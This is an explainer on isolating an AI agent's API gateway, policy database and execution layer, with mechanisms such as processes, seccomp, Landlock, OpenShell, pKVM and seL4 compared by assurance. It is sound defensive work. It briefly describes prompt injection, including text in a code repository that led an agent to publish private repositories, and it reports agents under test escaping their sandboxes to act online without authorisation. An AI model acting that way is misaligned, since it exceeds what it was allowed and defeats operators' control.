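# Isolating the API layer, policy database and execution layer of an AI agent: mechanisms ranked by assurance

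## What an agent authorization system consists of

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions by calling tools. A tool call is a short structured request, usually the name of a tool and the values to run it with, such as "refund, order 8812, $35". The model produces only the request, and a separate program has to carry it out, so the request can be checked first. An agent authorization system is the set of components that receives these requests, decides which ones the operator allows, and carries out only those.

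Take a customer-service agent at an online shop. Customers write to it about late or broken goods, and it may refund up to $50 per order. Anything above that goes to a member of staff. The shop could write the limit into the agent's instructions, but a language model can misread an instruction, and a customer's message can steer it away from one. So the shop puts the limit in software outside the agent, in three layers:

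- The API layer receives the agent's requests, establishes who is asking and passes them on for a decision. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts.)
- The policy database holds the rules and the data they rely on, here the $50 limit and the record of past refunds.
- The execution layer carries out approved actions. It holds the credential for the shop's account with its payment provider. If the agent writes code, the code runs here too.

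The limit holds only if neither the agent nor any code it runs can change or bypass the rule. That depends on how firmly the builder has isolated the layers from the agent and from one another. Isolation mechanisms range from ordinary operating-system processes to protected areas inside the processor, and they differ considerably in strength and in the evidence behind them.

### One refund, step by step

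A customer whose mug arrived broken asks for $35 back on order 8812.

1. The agent sends a tool call with the order number and the amount. A signed token goes with it, a small piece of data that identifies the agent and the customer it is working for.
2. The API layer verifies the signature, checks the form of the call and turns it into a question: may this agent, for this customer, refund $35 on order 8812?
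3. The policy decision point, the component that compares a request with the rules, reads the $50 limit and the record of earlier refunds on the order. There are none, so the answer is allow.
4. The API layer passes the request to the execution layer, which sends the refund with the shop's payment credential and records it.

If the customer asks for another $20 an hour later, the total would reach $55. The decision point denies the request, and it never reaches the execution layer.

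Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar service. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy engine that holds the rules and is attached to a gateway, which intercepts traffic between agents and tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a refund as its example. The gateway takes the user from the token, the action from the name of the tool, and the order number and amount from the tool call. A rule then permits the user "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500. A request for $450 passes, and in a test that AWS supplies, a request for $750 should fail. The engine denies a request if no rule matches or if any "forbid" rule matches, even when "permit" rules also match. For trying out rules, the engine has a log-only mode that evaluates every request and records the decision, but blocks nothing until an operator switches it to enforcement.

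Unlike the AWS example, the shop's rule requires a running total because its limit applies per order. In the AWS example, the decision point receives the amount of the current request from the agent. The total already refunded has to come from the shop's own records, since the agent could understate it. An attacker who can reset those records can bypass the limit without changing the rule, so the policy database has to include the data as well as the rules.

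### The standard names for the parts

Engineers mostly use the names from XACML, an access-control standard. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines the first four names below, and the last comes from Axiomatics, a company that sells authorization software.

| Standard name | Function | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | Requests a decision and carries it out | The gateway in the API layer |
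| Policy decision point | Compares the request with the rules and answers | A service that the gateway calls |
| Policy administration point | Creates the rules | The tool with which a manager sets the $50 limit |
| Policy information point | Supplies data for the decision | The record of past refunds |
| Policy retrieval point | Stores the rules | The policy database |

Designs differ in which of the three layers holds the decision point. AWS keeps it in the same engine as the rules, while other designs run it as a separate service. Wherever it runs, it needs as much protection as the rules, because an attacker who controls it can approve any request, regardless of what the policy database contains.

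At the administration point, people translate their intentions into code, and even published examples contain mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit on refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule it prints permits only amounts under 500, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the decision point would also enforce a harmful one.

The exchange between enforcement point and decision point now has its own standard. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that members of the foundation, an industry body for identity standards, approved it in January 2026. According to Alex Olivier, who co-chairs the working group behind the standard, the decision point must return a refusal as an ordinary answer and a malformed request as an error. This lets the enforcement point tell a refusal from a breakdown.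 For refunds, it should block the payment in either case.

How to turn a tool call into such a question is less settled. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a mapping for tool calls in the Model Context Protocol, a common format by which agents find and call tools. The OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted the profile as official working-group text in June, while it was still a draft.

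### Two published designs

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a system with the three layers above, for agents that change cloud infrastructure. The gateway checks the format of a request and sends it to Open Policy Agent, a widely used decision point. If Open Policy Agent denies the request, the gateway returns an error. Otherwise, the gateway puts a job in a queue. A short-lived program called a runner picks up the job, creates a temporary workspace and makes the change. The runner then deletes the workspace, even if the job failed. The agent never holds a credential for the infrastructure.

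The article presents this as a demonstration. Its workspaces separate jobs only logically, with no restricted accounts or network rules to enforce the separation. The policy layer checks a fingerprint of the approved plan, but nothing ties that fingerprint to what the runner then executes. In the shop, a $35 refund could be approved with no proof that the execution layer sent that refund and not another. The rules also contain a mistake, since the text limits changes to office hours in UTC but the printed code uses New York time.

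*Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes an "authorization fabric" that combines enforcement and decision in one service and keeps the rules in a central store. For example, when a finance agent requests permission to create a purchase order for 70,000, above the 50,000 limit for an analyst, the service replies that a person must approve it first. The agent's own workflow calls the service and acts on the reply, so the post warns that no other path through the workflow may lead to the tool. The InfoQ design is better for a builder who doubts the agent, because its gateway stands between the agent and the infrastructure, and a workflow that skips the check cannot act on the infrastructure.

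### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a check dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study of how to stop a user with legitimate access from subverting the system with their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements.

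- It must be tamperproof. If the agent can alter the gateway's code or the $50 rule, the check is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself. A nightly job that issues bulk refunds without asking is such a program.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. This requirement concerns assurance, the grounds for believing that a protection does what its maker claims.

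Anderson then checked a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 running GCOS III, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The system also failed the tampering requirement, since several teams had already broken into it.

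### Complete mediation, least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew design principles from this kind of experience. Two of these principles apply directly to agents.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, extends this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and warns against reusing remembered answers. Suppose the gateway allows the refund agent to refund $30 on an order and, to save time, remembers that answer. A second $30 refund then goes through without a new check, and the shop has paid out $60. Mediation is also incomplete if the agent can reach the payment provider without going through the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* offers "deterministic enforcement"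 only for actions that go through the gateway, so it doesn't cover that route.

Least privilege means that each program and user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. The refund agent needs no payment credential. The execution layer needs one that covers refunds but not transfers to arbitrary accounts. The API layer needs permission to get decisions but not to write rules. If one of these parts fails, the damage is limited to what that part could do. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) counts least privilege among the staples of security practice and complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive".

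An authorization system can check every request and still allow a harmful one if it doesn't consider who the request is for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost. The compiler had authority both from its own permissions and from the user's, and it could not indicate which it was using.

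The refund agent is in the same position because it serves all customers and can therefore refund any order. If a customer quotes a stranger's order number and asks for $40, the request is within the agent's limit, so a rule that checks only the agent and the amount allows it. The usual fix is to include the customer in the authorization request and require that the order belong to that customer. The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* gives a worked example in which the human user is the subject of the request and the agent appears as context, so a rule can use both.

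The company first let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the additions spread through the system. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and proves the right to use it. In the shop, a customer who signs in would give the agent tickets for their own orders, and the agent could refund only an order whose ticket it had received.

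### What an attacker gains from each layer

An attacker who controls the API layer can forge requests. This layer supplies the requester's identity to the decision point, so the attacker can attribute a request to any customer or employee, and the decision point will apply the policy correctly to a false identity. The layer also enforces the decision, so the attacker can pass on refunds that nobody approved, unless the execution layer requires proof of approval. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described a related weakness in most operating systems of the time, in which a service could not determine which program had called it and so could not check whether the request was proper.

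An attacker who controls the policy database can change the rules. If the attacker changes the refund limit to $50,000, every component still works as designed and the log shows properly approved refunds. The same volume notes that an intruder may directly target the file of authorized users, and that the programs that maintain authorizations are expected to belong inside the protected core. To determine whether someone can reach a file, Saltzer and Schroeder write, one must check the current permissions, whether that person can change them, and whether that person can change who may change them. Giving the refund agent a read-only copy of the rules therefore provides little protection if the agent can reach the manager's administration tool.

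An attacker's main target in the execution layer is the payment credential. With it, the attacker can contact the payment provider directly, bypassing both the $50 rule and the shop's log. Only the limits that the provider itself enforces on the credential then restrict the loss. Code written by the agent is a particular concern because it runs in the same layer as the credential unless the builder divides the layer further.

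### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

A process is a running program and its own memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls memory, files and devices for every process on the machine. To open a file or send data over the network, a process must make a system call to the kernel. The kernel also stops one process from reading another's memory. If the three layers of the refund system run as three processes on one machine, they share a kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel controls all three.

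A virtual machine is an imitation of a computer that can run a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them apart. Anderson called it "an operating system for running an operating system". If each layer has its own virtual machine, an attacker who takes over one layer's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the others. Anderson also noted that virtual machines make it harder to share data and programs. The layers of the refund system share little, but they must exchange requests and answers, so some opening between them remains however strong the separation.

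## Setting out the threats and the evidence for a ranking

How firmly the shop must separate its three layers depends on who might attack them and from where. An attack on the refund system can damage four properties.

- Secrecy means that nobody reads data they have no right to see, such as the payment credential.
- Integrity means that nobody changes data or triggers actions without permission, for example by raising the $50 limit.
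- Freshness means that the system works with the latest version of its data. An attacker violates it by replacing today's record of refunds with yesterday's, which engineers call a rollback.
- Availability means that the system keeps answering.

### Five attacker positions

The table lists five positions that an attacker can hold, roughly in order of how much of the system each one controls.

| Attacker's position | Layer exposed | At stake |
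|---|---|---|
| Text that steers the agent | API layer, through the agent's own requests | Integrity, and secrecy of anything the agent may read |
| Code running in the execution layer | Execution layer, and the others if the code gets out | Secrecy, integrity, availability |
| Control of the host kernel | Every layer that runs on that kernel | All four |
| Hostile administrator or cloud operator | Every layer, with its storage and backups | All four, freshness in particular |
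| Physical access to the machine | Every layer on the machine, including its protected hardware | All four |

Steering text is the weakest attacker position, because the attacker controls only words that the agent reads, such as an instruction hidden in a complaint. The agent then sends a well-formed request with its own valid token. The request arrives through the channel built for requests, so isolation does not help and only the rules limit the damage. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which text planted in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository that its user could reach.

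Code in the execution layer may come from the agent or from a software package that the agent installed. It can read anything it can access, and it can use up memory and processor time until refunds stop. In another incident from Ganesan's paper, malicious versions of a package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any local program could read the keys on disk. The agent itself is also a possible attacker. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 after agents under test left their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions on the internet.

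An attacker who controls the kernel of the machine that hosts the layers controls every ordinary process on it. Some designs take this power away from the kernel, including pKVM (protected kernel-based virtual machine), a hypervisor that Google develops for Android. *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)* (2022) describes how it works. While the device starts, the Linux kernel hands the processor's hypervisor level over to pKVM, which then sets up a map of the memory that the kernel may use. From then on the kernel runs as a guest, alongside other guests whose memory it cannot read. But the kernel still schedules those guests, so an attacker who controls it can keep a protected guest from running.

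An administrator can copy a disk, stop a machine or restore last week's backup of the refund record without exploiting a flaw. Encryption does not prevent this rollback, because the old copy still decrypts. The system needs separate evidence of which version is newest, such as a counter that can only increase, kept where the administrator cannot reset it. A cloud operator also controls the hypervisor, so running each layer in its own ordinary virtual machine does not keep the operator out.

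An attacker with physical access to the machine can attach instruments to its memory or replace parts. Even software without errors can then fail, because it relies on the hardware behaving as documented. Physical access does not always give an attacker more power than an administrator has, because someone who steals a server has the hardware but not the operator's passwords.

### Strength and assurance

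A mechanism's strength is what it withstands when it works as intended. Assurance is the grounds for believing that it does work that way. Suppose a company claims that its new enclave, a protected area for one program, keeps out the cloud operator, but nobody outside the company has examined it. This is a strong claim with low assurance. The seL4 kernel has higher assurance because its makers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs apart, though they don't claim that it withstands tampering with the chip.

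Certification schemes separate what a product does from how evaluators check it. SESIP, a scheme for certifying the components of connected devices, has a set of requirements for each. Forestieri and Wallace (2026), in slides for the industry body GlobalPlatform, describe the scheme's five levels as a measure of confidence. Software isolation and resistance to physical attack are separate functions in the scheme, and a product can reach a high level without offering both.

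Builders can compare isolation mechanisms using five kinds of evidence: the size of the trusted computing base, the width of the interface, published flaws, independent certification and machine-checked proof.

### Size and interface

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. A smaller one has fewer places for errors, and people can examine all of it, which was Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. Linux has millions of lines of code, while the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly when it was first verified, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built and verified it. *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A* notes that pKVM is small enough for people to examine every place where it manages the processor's store of address translations, which is notoriously delicate to do.

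Code size is indirect evidence, since a short program can still be wrong. Line counts also depend on what people include. The count for a hypervisor usually leaves out the processor and its built-in software, although the protection depends on them too.

The interface is the set of requests that isolated code can make to the outside. *TinyContainer* (Buil, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with a narrow interface. The system runs several small programs, called containers, on a single microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors and household devices. A container reaches anything outside itself through four functions (open, read, write and close), whereas a Linux process can make several hundred different system calls. When a container tries to open a temperature sensor, for example, TinyContainer checks the request against a signed list of permissions that came with the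 container, and the call fails if the sensor is not on the list.

The number of functions can be a misleading measure, however. Each of TinyContainer's openings leads to a driver, the host software that does the work, and Buil and colleagues state that the isolation depends on this code being correct. The inputs a function accepts also matter. If the shop's execution layer accepts only an order number and an amount, an attacker can do little with it. If it accepts any database command, its interface is wide even though it has only one function.

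### Certification and published flaws

Published flaws are more direct evidence, because each one is a case where the protection failed or could have failed. But the count depends on how hard people have looked and on whether the maker publishes the flaws they find. A new product may have no reported flaws because no one has tested it.

Certification means that an independent laboratory has evaluated a product against a set standard. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria. One part of it, BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines the assurance requirements that make up the standard's levels. GlobalPlatform explains that SESIP adapts the Common Criteria to connected devices and their parts. SESIP's five levels differ in what the evaluator does and in how capable an attacker the product should resist.

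| SESIP level | What the evaluator does | Attacker's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the developer's self-assessment for consistency and clarity | Basic |
| 2 | Tries to break in without seeing the source code | Basic |
| 3 | Reviews the source code and tries to break in | Enhanced basic |
| 4 | Searches methodically for weaknesses and tests independently, with added controls on development and delivery | Moderate |
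| 5 | Does a more advanced search and independent tests, with stricter controls on the product's life cycle | High |

pKVM has a certificate at level 5. TrustCB's *SESIP certificates*, the certifier's own list, dates it to 30 July 2025 and gives the certified version as 14-6.1. It is the only entry that the list shows at level 5, and almost all the others are at level 3 or below. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* explains that level 5 includes the Common Criteria's most demanding vulnerability analysis, which assumes well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Google adds that many trusted execution environments in use have no formal certificate or a lower one.

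The laboratory was DEKRA, a testing company. Its *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) reports that DEKRA staff built special tools for the analysis and that the evaluation covered only software. The certificate therefore provides no evidence of protection against someone who opens the phone and attacks its chips.

Anyone relying on a SESIP certificate also has to check which functions it covers. According to Forestieri and Wallace, every product must be able to prove its identity and, unless the maker justifies an exception, receive secure updates, but isolation is optional. In May 2026 the committee in charge of SESIP was still considering how levels 4 and 5 should apply to products without an existing Common Criteria certificate. Makers can build on a certified component and have evaluators test only the differences, but a hypervisor's certificate doesn't cover the shop's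 own software, including its refund rules.

Seven months after the certificate, Android (2026) listed eight flaws in pKVM in its March security bulletin and rated five of them critical. All eight allow elevation of privilege, meaning a program can gain rights it should not have. Devices with a security patch level of 5 March 2026 or later have the fixes. The bulletin does not give the affected versions of pKVM, so the certified version may not have contained these flaws.

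The certificate is still much stronger evidence than the maker's own claims, because skilled outsiders spent considerable effort attacking the software. But it covers only the version they tested, and they may have missed errors. A builder should check which version the certificate names, which version the machine runs and which patches have come out since the evaluation.

### Machine-checked proof

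Tests show how a program behaves only in the cases people try, while a mathematical proof can cover every case. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step. The best-known example in operating systems is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel with only basic services such as memory protection and messages between programs. Its developers wrote a precise specification of the kernel's behavior, then used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code behaves only as specified.

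For some configurations, the seL4 project has also proved that the machine code matches the C code. Its proofs for these configurations also show that the kernel stops one program from changing data without authorisation, interfering with another's access to resources or learning another's information without permission. The proofs therefore cover integrity, availability and secrecy, as defined above. They do not cover freshness, because a program with permission to write the refund record may also write an old version of it.

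The first proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the verification at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including designing and programming the kernel.

The record since then supports the proof. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. Its developers did find defects in configurations they had not verified, such as those for several processor cores, and small ones in code that the proof assumes is correct, such as the start-up code. The project also cites a study of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with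 a similar proof. They found no cases of wrong machine code in the development version of early 2011, but found some in every other compiler they tested.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions. The hardware must work correctly and nobody may have tampered with it, so the proofs offer nothing against a physical attacker. Devices that write to memory directly, as network cards often do, must not overwrite the kernel. The secrecy proof leaves out timing, so a program might still infer another's data from how long operations take.

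The builder must also configure the system correctly. If the shop gives the execution layer permission to write to the policy database, seL4 will allow those writes. Code written by the agent can then raise the refund limit, even though seL4's proofs still hold.

Proof has been too expensive for most software, but the cost is falling quickly. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two language models had failed to prove a theorem from the seL4 project after about a minute of reasoning. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These properties are narrower than those proved for seL4. One is that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.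 The label "formally verified" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which property was proved and under which assumptions.

### Sandbox and safebox

Buil and colleagues distinguish sandbox isolation, which limits what the code inside can do to the host and to other programs, from safebox isolation, which limits what the surrounding system can do to the code inside. Their examples of safeboxes include TrustZone, a protected area in Arm processors. TinyContainer is a sandbox, and it stops any container that runs past its time limit. Its containers need not trust one another, but they must all trust the host, which could read their data or deny them the resources to run.

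The refund system may need both a sandbox and a safebox. Code that the agent wrote belongs in the sandbox, to protect everything else from it. If the shop does not trust its cloud operator, the policy database and the decision point belong in the safebox, to protect them from the host.

If the shop confuses the two, it can end up with strong protection against the wrong attacker. If it puts the agent's code in an enclave, the operator can no longer read the code or its data. But an enclave does not by itself restrain the code inside it, which can still send anything over whatever network connection the enclave has and can use the payment credential if that is in there too. The enclave can also make supervision harder, because the host's monitoring tools cannot inspect the code. If the shop puts the policy database in a sandbox, an attacker who takes over the database program cannot easily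 reach the rest of the machine, but the administrator can still change the rules.

No single ranking from weak to strong fits every case. An enclave protects better than a sandbox against a cloud operator, but worse against hostile code in the execution layer. Some mechanisms work in both directions. For example, pKVM protects its guests from the Linux kernel and the kernel from its guests. But it cannot distinguish a guest using its network connection to issue a proper refund from one using it to steal.

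### A published scale for agents

Ganesan's paper contains one of the few published scales made for agents, with four levels for how well an agent's keys are protected. In its design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator holds the keys and signs the agent's requests, so the agent never has a credential to leak. A service that receives a signed request also receives the key's protection level.

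- At AL0, ordinary software holds the keys.
- At AL1, the operating system's key store holds them without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity issued by its cloud platform.
- At AL2, dedicated security hardware holds them, but nothing isolates the software on the host.
- At AL3, a trusted execution environment holds them and also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware records which software is running.

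A service can then set a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without knowing every manufacturer's hardware. Ganesan expects developers' laptops to reach AL2 in most cases and cloud machines with suitable processors to reach AL3.

AL stands for "assurance level", but the scale mainly ranks systems by where they hold their keys, which is a matter of strength rather than assurance. AL3 covers hardware from AMD, Intel, Arm and Amazon, whatever flaws or certificates each product has. Some attacks also remain possible at the higher levels. At AL2, malicious code on the same machine cannot copy the key, but it can send the authenticator something to sign. The authenticator therefore signs only for programs it started itself, a check that Ganesan concedes is weaker on some platforms. Even at AL3, a customer's message can steer the agent into issuing any refund the rules permit.

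Ganesan assumes that no attacker has administrator or kernel rights on a developer's machine, and excludes physical attacks on secure hardware. The threat model does include a network attacker who might record a signed request and resend it, so each signature includes a one-time challenge from the service and a counter that must increase. Availability is less protected because an administrator can stop the authenticator, although the signed records would then show a gap. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so the case for the design rests on argument, not on tests of a working system.

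## Running the layers as separate processes

The simplest way to separate the refund system's layers is to run each as its own process on one machine. This needs no special hardware, because every general-purpose operating system keeps processes separate. But the layers still share a kernel, so their separation depends on that kernel and how the shop configures it.

Some agent software lacks even this separation. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supplies policies and approvals for agents, but its policy engine runs in the same process as the agents, as *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) points out. Code that runs inside a process can generally change anything in that process's memory. If the shop's $50 limit were in the same process as the agent, malicious code in a package that the agent loaded could overwrite it.

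### How the kernel keeps processes apart

Suppose the shop has a Linux machine with four user accounts, called "agent", "gateway", "policy" and "payments", and runs one process under each. The kernel then separates the processes in four ways.

1. **Memory.** Each process has its own address space, a private map from the addresses that the program uses to places in physical memory. The processor consults this map at every access, and only the kernel can change it. The agent's map has no entry for the memory where the payments process keeps its credential, so no address that the agent can use leads there.
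2. **Accounts.** The kernel labels each process with the number of its user account, and any program that the process starts inherits the label. An ordinary process cannot switch to another account. The administrator account, called root, can switch to any account and bypass most other checks.
3. **File permissions.** Each file has an owner and a record of who may read, write or run it. When a process opens a file, the kernel compares the process's account with that record. The shop lets only "policy" write the file with the $50 limit and only "payments" read the file with the credential.
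4. **Local sockets.** A local socket is a connection point for programs on the same machine. When a process connects to the payments process, the kernel reports the caller's account number. The caller does not supply this number, so the agent cannot pose as the gateway. The payments process drops every connection that does not come from "gateway".

The account number does not identify which customer the agent is serving, so the request still needs its signed token. It also does not distinguish between two programs that run under the same account.

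### Seccomp and Landlock

Even under its own account, the agent's code can read many system files and connect to any internet address. It can also make any system call, and each call runs kernel code that may contain a flaw. Linux has two mechanisms for restricting what the code can do, and a program can apply both to itself without administrator rights.

Seccomp restricts system calls. A launcher gives the kernel a short filter before the untrusted program starts, and the kernel applies it to every later call. The program cannot remove the filter, and any program it starts inherits it. The filter can check which call the program is making and the call's numeric arguments, but it cannot read a file name or network address stored in the program's memory. It can therefore block all attempts to open files, but it cannot allow one folder and forbid another. For decisions of that kind, seccomp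 can pause a call and pass it to a supervising process.

With Landlock, the launcher lists the folders that a program may read or write, and the kernel blocks access to all others, even if the account's own permissions would allow it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) explains that newer versions of Landlock also restrict network ports and some kinds of contact with other processes. Landlock can limit the execution layer to port 443, which most web services use, but not to a particular server, such as the payment provider's. Containers add namespaces and read-only file systems to these restrictions.

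### Privilege separation

OpenSSH, which most administrators use to log in to remote machines, showed how to divide one program along these lines. Its server needs root rights to start a session for any user, and it must also read data from clients before authenticating them. Originally one process did both, so a bug in the code that read network data could give an attacker full control of the machine.

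In 2002, OpenSSH's developers split the server into two processes. A small process called the monitor keeps root privileges and the server's private keys. A second process runs under an account with almost no privileges and communicates with the connecting client. It can send the monitor only a short list of requests, such as checking a password, and the monitor refuses any request that does not fit the current stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the second process gains very little, because the monitor still decides which requests to carry out.

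The refund system can use the same division, with the agent as the process that handles connections from untrusted users and the payments process as the monitor. The privileged part must still be free of serious errors. In 2024, researchers at the security company Qualys reported a timing error in OpenSSH's privileged code that could give an outsider root access on many Linux servers. Version 9.8 fixed it.

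### OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under restrictions. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an older design in which a supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. By October 2026, NVIDIA had made the supervisor completely separate from the sandbox (NVIDIA, 2026).

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of the newer design fit together. Operators enter policies and credentials at a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. (OpenShell's gateway manages the system, whereas the shop's gateway handles individual requests.) The agent runs in the sandbox as the child of a small process called the broker. If code in the sandbox tries to contact the payment provider, four things happen.

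1. The broker catches the network call with seccomp and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, using Open Policy Agent, the same decision point as in the InfoQ design. For some kinds of traffic, NVIDIA explains, it can allow a read and block a write to the same service.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection itself and adds the real credential.
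4. The supervisor relays the data in both directions. The credential never enters the sandbox.

The broker has no special rights, and Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker can take it over. OpenShell limits the damage by placing the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocking every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. An attacker who controls the broker still has to get requests past the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues go further and rebuild OpenShell with the supervisor in trusted hardware.

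OpenShell restricts file access and processes with Landlock, seccomp and a non-root account. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can change these restrictions only by recreating the sandbox, but can change network rules and access to credentials while the agent is running. This makes it easy to give a running agent access to another service, but it also lets an attacker who can send policy updates widen the agent's access without recreating the sandbox.

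A component called the policy prover guards against some bad updates by using formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit the organisation set. The proof covers only the rules, so the supervisor could still enforce them incorrectly.

NVIDIA claims that an agent cannot override OpenShell's policies "even if compromised". OpenShell relies on existing Linux isolation mechanisms, according to Open Source For You, so the claim holds only if the supervisor and the kernel work correctly. Separate containers on one machine still share that kernel.

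### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock confines single commands, such as a script that an agent has just written, on a developer's own machine. It needs neither administrator rights nor a container.

Sandlock uses Landlock for rules that can be set before a command runs, such as which folders it may read, and the kernel enforces these on its own. Sandlock can't check a connection to a particular server until the command supplies the address, so the kernel pauses the call and notifies Sandlock's supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it approved the original call instead, the kernel would read the address again, and the command might have changed it after the check.

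In Wang and Zheng's test, this detour raised the median round-trip time for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds. The delay hardly matters to an agent that waits 0.1 to 10 seconds for each response from its language model.

Sandlock can also chain commands that have different permissions. The shop could let one command read customers' complaints without network access, then pass an order number and an amount to a second command that can reach the gateway. Wang and Zheng point out that this restricts what each command can do but not the content that passes between them. A malicious complaint could still make the first command pass on the wrong order number.

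The evidence for Sandlock's security is thin so far. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden folder and connecting to an unlisted server, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all ten. The restrictions therefore work in ordinary use, but a skilled attacker would try other things. Sandlock's protection also depends on the program that runs the agent being trustworthy, and it does not cover kernel flaws or side channels, which are leaks through timing or shared hardware. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead when one machine runs hostile code from several customers.

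Sandlock's main advantage is its fast start-up, which matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and each one needs a fresh sandbox. Wang and Zheng compare start-up times as follows.

| System | What it starts | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | A process restricted by Landlock and seccomp | 6 ms |
| firejail or bubblewrap | A process with a restricted view of the system | 30 ms |
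| Firecracker | A small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A program on a substitute kernel that runs as ordinary software | 200 ms |
| Rootless Docker | A container, without administrator rights | 300 ms |

The test machine had a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a line of text and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 ms to the unprotected command's time, and ordinary Docker with administrator rights took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The paper describes this test only for these three setups. It does not explain where the other four figures in the table come from, so they are rough guides at best.

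### What agent projects use

Many agent projects use process separation or no isolation. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available projects that supply the software around a language model. Of these, 17% had no isolation, 45% used separate processes, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running code in a language-level sandbox.

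Wei found the projects through keyword searches, references in other papers, a review of widely discussed projects and links from projects already on the list. The list closed on 23 March 2026. Most projects had at least about 500 lines of code, and 67 of the 70 were open source. The sample is neither random nor complete, and closed commercial systems may differ. AI agents helped read the code, but human researchers made the final judgments. The researchers also re-examined 15 projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

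The 45% figure probably overstates how many projects have the protection described above, because Wei counts a project as using process separation if it runs commands in a partially separated child process. A child process runs under its parent's account unless the builder changes it.

Wei also reports that every project with containers had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. But the survey gives 89% as the share of projects with both, which is impossible if only 31% use containers. The survey is good evidence that weak isolation is common, but weaker evidence about which protections projects use together.

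### How process separation fails

The most basic mistake is to run two layers under the same account. If the agent and the payments process share an account, file permissions no longer keep the agent from the payment credential. The agent can also stop the payments process and, on some systems, read its memory with debugging tools. Checking the account number on a local socket connection can't distinguish the two processes either, because the kernel reports the same number for both.

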